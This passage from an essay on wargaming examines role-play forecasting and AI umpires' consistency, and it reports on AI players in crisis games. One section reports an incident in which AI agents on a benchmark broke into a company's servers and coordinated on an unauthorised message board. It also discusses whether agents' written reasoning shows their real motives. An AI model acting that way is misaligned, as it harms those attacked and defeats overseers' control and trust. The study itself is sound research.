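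The script influences these results too. The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so players were likely to ask for better ways to identify attackers. The exercise also cannot show whether China would answer the back channel, because nobody plays China.

RAND has used the format widely. RAND researcher Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year and described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". A later report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident. The players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations in total.

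### Can role-play forecast anything?

The designers of Intelligence Rising are more hopeful about prediction. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong in which people who acted out a conflict predicted its outcome better than people who only thought about it.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Each student in a role-play read a description of one role and then of the conflict. The students negotiated in character, usually for up to an hour, then chose the option on a short list that matched their decision. Green counted their choice as a correct forecast if the real parties had made the same decision. Other students and 21 experts in game theory chose from the same list using their judgement alone. The role-plays were right 64%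 of the time, the game theorists 37% and the other students 28%, about the same as chance.

Critics suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better, so Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. He also dropped one of the original six, about a drug company's response to a harmful product, because the consumers on the other side had no role in it. This was the only conflict in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts.

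| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay claim | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of an American telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment decision | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
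| Employee's pay grievance in New Zealand | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. The most common role-play result was correct in seven of them, so repeating a role-play with different groups gave a better forecast than relying on one group. The benefit seems to come from the interaction. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong report that novices who acted out nine conflicts together were 60% accurate, while people who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position forecast badly.

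Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, thought the original design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. He was not an independent judge, since Green had built on his research and used his data. Green points out that eight conflicts are a small sample and may not be representative. There is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so Green tested their judgement more than their theory. Researchers drew up the list of options for six of the eight conflicts after those conflicts were over, and Green would like more tests on unresolved conflicts.

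AI futures meet some of the conditions under which Armstrong expects role-play to work well, since they involve large changes and parties in conflict. But Green's students had to predict only one decision, from a list that included the right answer. Players in Intelligence Rising have no list, and each turn builds on the last. If they could predict each of five successive decisions with 62% accuracy, and their errors were independent, they would get the whole sequence right about 9% of the time. Dice and the facilitator's rulings would add further errors, whereas the role-players in Green's experiments reached the outcome themselves, without an umpire.

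The designers of Intelligence Rising set technological progress to run faster than they expected, and by 2024 this pace had proved surprisingly accurate. Their one good forecast came from the game's technology tree, not from the players' actions. They also built the game around large companies and treated start-ups as outside shocks, although start-ups went on to produce many of the leading systems.

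Green's method would suit a narrower question, such as whether two governments close to deploying dangerous systems would sign a particular inspection agreement. Organisers could list the possible decisions in advance, have many groups negotiate from the same starting point and take the most common result as the forecast. Intelligence Rising games diverge too much to combine in this way. RAND already repeats its scenarios, but it would need a second team to play China and enough time for the two sides to reach a decision before it could produce such a forecast.

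## Testing AI referees: a matrix-style exercise on an AI security incident

Dstl found that umpires judge similar actions differently, but it gave no figures for how much. The variation is easier to measure when the umpire is an AI system, because an analyst can resubmit the same actions to an umpire that has no memory of the first run. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), Daniel Epstein did this with 378 actions from an exercise by the Long Game Project, a consultancy that runs tabletop exercises so leaders can practise decisions while the stakes are low. Epstein, a researcher at Monash University in Melbourne, founded the project, so he was testing his own product. He acknowledges that the project could profit if more people adopt the methods he studied.

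The exercise explores the aftermath of a real incident, particularly what investigators could prove about the intentions of the AI agents involved. In July 2026, agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

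Its seven roles are the AI lab, its rivals, the hacked platform, a regulator, a team of investigators, a group of sceptics and the next generation of agents. There are six turns of a month each. Three versions of the game differ in what the actors accept as proof of intent, which may be the agents' written reasoning, their behaviour alone, or their reasoning backed by a second source. Epstein used three games of each version, with different dice rolls, for a total of nine games with 42 actions each. The project had published four findings from them:

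- The lab let outside investigators examine the third phase of the incident, which it had kept in-house (3 of 9 games).
- The actors adopted a condition on the release of future agents (9 of 9).
- The investigators acknowledged a weakness they share with the sceptics, which is that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted (8 of 9).
- The next generation of agents took up its predecessors' work (6 of 9).

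Every player's actions in these games came from a fixed script, so the second finding means only that, with this script and these rules, the condition went through regardless of the dice rolls. It is not evidence that a real regulator would get its way.

### One roll, two rulings

As in a matrix game, every action comes with reasons. But the script supplies the reasons against as well as those in favour, so no opponent objects, and the player also states the odds of success. The published rule turns those odds into a difficulty, the number that a roll of a 20-sided die must reach:

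difficulty = (100 − stated odds) / 5, rounded, + 1

Each reason in favour adds 1 to the roll and each reason against subtracts 1, up to a total of 3 in either direction. A player's resources can shift the roll further. If a player claims a 60% chance, the difficulty is 40/5 + 1 = 9. Twelve of the 20 faces show 9 or more, so without any bonus the action succeeds 60% of the time. With a bonus of 2, a roll of 7 or 8 also succeeds, which raises the chance to 70%.

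In Epstein's example, the die shows 10. The bonus brings it to 12, which beats the difficulty of 9, so the action succeeds. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it set the difficulty. It chose 12 with no bonus, so the action failed. Gemini's ruling gave the action a 45% chance of success instead of 70%. The two rulings lead to different outcomes only on rolls from 7 to 11, a quarter of the possibilities, so counting changed outcomes misses many disagreements between umpires.

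The rule is rigid, but it depends on the player's own estimate of the odds. Someone who claims 80% instead of 60% gains 20 percentage points without making a better argument. The rule also counts players' reasons twice if they already allowed for them in their estimate. On average, players claimed a 58.5% chance and the rule gave them 74.3%. Dstl's CONTESTED avoids this problem because its designers set the odds in advance.

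### Running the same umpire twice

Epstein kept the actions, their order and the dice rolls fixed and changed only the umpire. Under semi-rigid adjudication, an AI umpire started from the rule's numbers and could adjust them within limits if it gave reasons. Under free adjudication, it set the difficulty from its own assessment of the action. He ran each method twice with Gemini and twice with Anthropic's Opus 5. The table shows how many outcomes changed on the second run.

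| AI umpire | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

In a game of 42 actions, a second run would change about one to three outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and six or seven under free adjudication. The share of outcomes that changed was about 3 percentage points higher when one AI replaced the other than when the same AI ran again, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. The choice between these two AIs therefore affected consistency less than the amount of freedom the umpire had.

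Epstein expected umpires to vary less when they start from a given number. But the umpires did not simply copy the rule. Opus was more consistent than Gemini, even though it kept the rule's difficulty in only 16% of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini.

Semi-rigid adjudication tied the difficulty much more closely to the players' own claims, a drawback that the table does not show. The correlation was −0.93 for Gemini and −0.65 for Opus, compared with −0.31 and −0.41 under free adjudication (−1 would mean that the difficulty followed the claims exactly). Players therefore gain more from overconfidence when the umpire starts from the rule. Organisers could keep the consistency and avoid this problem by starting from odds set by someone other than the player.

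Epstein also tried a panel, adapted from estimative probability. Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 each ruled separately, and he used the median of their overall odds. He had to compare overall odds because the systems reached similar odds in different ways. On one action, one panel member set a difficulty of 17 with a bonus of 9 and another set 11 with a bonus of 3, which both give a 65% chance of success.

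The panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes the rule had produced. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so total successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked only the umpire's overall success rate would see almost no difference, but the players would notice the changes because the story depends on whether the regulator or the lab got its way.

Mouat treats a wide spread of estimates in a human group as a sign of a disagreement worth discussing. Epstein predicted that the panel would change more outcomes where its members disagreed most, but it changed 9.1% of outcomes when the spread was narrow, 10.9% when it was medium and 10.5% when it was wide. The spread may still be useful, because Epstein compared the panel with the rule, not with a second run of the panel, and four umpires may agree closely that the rule's odds are wrong.

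The members' confidence is a bigger obstacle to using the panel the way Mouat uses a human group. Epstein counted a member as "not sure" if it reported a confidence below 0.4. The lowest confidence any member reported in 1,511 rulings was 0.56, so the panel produced none of the unsure votes that Mouat finds informative.

### Which findings survived

Epstein then worked out what the nine games would have shown under each AI umpire. The ranges below cover the panel, the single umpires and the second runs.

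| Finding | Rulings it rests on | Games under the published rule | Games under AI umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on future agents adopted | 190 | 9 | 8–9 |
| Outside investigators given access | 76 | 3 | 2–3 |
| New agents resume earlier work | 15 | 6 | 6–9 |
| Shared weakness acknowledged | 11 | 8 | 7–8 |

Three of the findings barely changed, but the one about the new agents was much less secure. Under the published rule, the new agents resumed their predecessors' work in two-thirds of the games, but under the panel they did so every time. Four of the six AI set-ups raised that count on their first run. When Epstein reran four set-ups, one gave a higher count than before and three gave lower counts.

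This finding depends on the success of one action, which accounts for just 15 rulings across the nine games. The condition on future agents depends on a running total reaching a threshold, and 190 rulings feed into that total, so changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Epstein therefore advises organisers to count the rulings behind each conclusion before they argue about which AI to use, which is easy if they have kept a log. But the number of rulings is not the only thing that matters. The finding about the shared weakness rested on only 11 rulings and never moved by more than one game. A finding that depends entirely on one action can probably withstand a change of umpire if that action is almost certain to succeed.

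None of these figures shows which rulings were right. An umpire that always gave the same poor ruling would score perfectly on Epstein's main measure. When Opus ruled freely, it overturned about one in eight of the rule's outcomes. Epstein attributes a little over half of those changes to Opus's inconsistency, but some of the rest may have corrected a poor rule. The exercise has no correct answers, and no human umpire has ruled on the same actions. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of them without seeing the AI rulings, which would be the first test of accuracy.

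The other major limit is that the players are scripted. In a live game, a lab that failed to keep investigators out would try something else next turn, and its rivals would respond. Epstein's players carry on as if nothing had changed. He chose this design so he could trace every changed outcome to the umpire, but it means he measured the effect on single rulings, not whole games. The design also leaves out the exchange of objections that distinguishes a matrix game from a dice roll with a written justification. His software can show a player the umpire's reasoning and allow one reply before the roll, but testing this feature would require live players.

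Military trials have also found that AI umpires do better with more structure. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a wargame in which an AI running everything alone told a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". When the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format, the AI followed them much better and gave clearer rulings, though the Centre published no figures.

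*Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (U.S. Army War College, 2025) describes a student game about an invasion of Taiwan that used AI more freely. Instructors uploaded both teams' plans and had a chatbot find where the plans clashed and recommend an outcome. They gave it no criteria, and it used three of its own, including how well each side had balanced risk against decisiveness. This resembled the free adjudication under which Epstein's umpires were least consistent. But instructors decided the outcomes of major battles themselves, leaving the AI to estimate losses, and before students saw a report, they corrected details the AI had made up.

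### AI systems as players

AI can also act as a player. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames. Snow Globe, a free program from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with the CIA, lets language models write their own moves, whereas most earlier systems chose from a fixed list. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) explains that each AI player receives a description of its character and the history of the game, then states what it will do. Another AI, acting as umpire, combines the plans into an account of what happens next. The designers added "Include unexpected consequences" to the umpire's instructions to produce accidents and surprises that no player intends.

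Hogan and Brennen tested whether the characters mattered in a crisis between two invented countries with nuclear weapons. They ran each pairing 20 times. War broke out once when both leaders were doves, 4 times when one was a hawk and 14 times when both were. The hawks were instructed to pursue their aims even if it meant starting a war, so the results mainly show that the models followed instructions. The umpire was also free to decide whether the plans led to fighting, and Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the exact frequencies.

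Humans can take any role in Snow Globe. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a geopolitical game that six people played in April 2025 with AI assistants that had characters such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Tactician. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey, which with only six players must mean three out of four, said that their assistant had suggested something they had not considered. All the respondents thought that their assistant "seemed accurate", but this is an impression rather than a test of accuracy.

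A test with an AI adversary received more expert scrutiny. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the AI combined military, legal, economic and media pressure consistently over five turns. When Norway tried to board the platform, for example, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, complained to the UN, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage. This divided the allies between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

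The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found the AI too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or tried to shock its opponents, and its plans never suffered from poor logistics or corruption. Its instructions penalised escalation, which may explain much of the caution. It also made mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy. It cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for an exclusion zone, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for one. In a matrix game, that objection would have lowered the move's odds of success. Without a human team playing Russia for comparison, the test can't show whether people would have done better.

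### Is all-AI play a wargame?

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, call it a "category error" to treat games in which AI systems play only one another as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study how people make decisions under pressure, with its value lying in the players' reasons and the discussion afterwards, whereas games between language models produce information about language models. Hogan and Brennen had already conceded part of the point, noting that a game with no human players is strictly a "simulated wargame".

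Panda and Reddie were responding to experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. They suspect that the models escalate because they learned from writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than how to back down or accept defeat. They see uses for AI in preparing scenarios, analysing transcripts and helping umpires judge whether an unusual move is plausible, with humans still making the players' decisions.

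*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* is the best reply, by League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They agree that all-AI games reveal much more about the models than about how humans would fight. But they expect governments to rely increasingly on AI advice, so the models' behaviour becomes part of what a wargame should study. They would define wargaming as the study of "decision-maker" cognition instead of human cognition.

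The disagreement is narrower than the label "category error" suggests. Panda and Reddie are right about how today's leaders would behave in a crisis, a question that even a thousand games between AI systems would not answer. But finding out what advice a particular model would give those leaders requires including that model in the game. Even then, an all-AI game does not show whether the leaders would take the advice.

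League and Dawson also doubt that the models are inherently aggressive. In their nuclear crisis game, AI players that set their own goals found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs wrote their own moves and, at first, chose their own goals, and League and Dawson accept that they cannot tell which difference mattered.

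Repetition alone would not reveal a model's bias either. League and Dawson compare relying on it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before, apparently because the model was reproducing the historical record.

They propose a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model, varying whether the players choose their own goals and whether they write their own moves or pick from a menu. They do not list the umpire as a variable. A designer can set fixed odds for every move on a menu, but an umpire has to judge the moves that players write themselves. If the model escalated more in one format than the other, the umpire's rulings could be the reason. To rule that out, the experimenters would have to replay the same moves under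 different umpires, as Epstein did, and run each umpire more than once.
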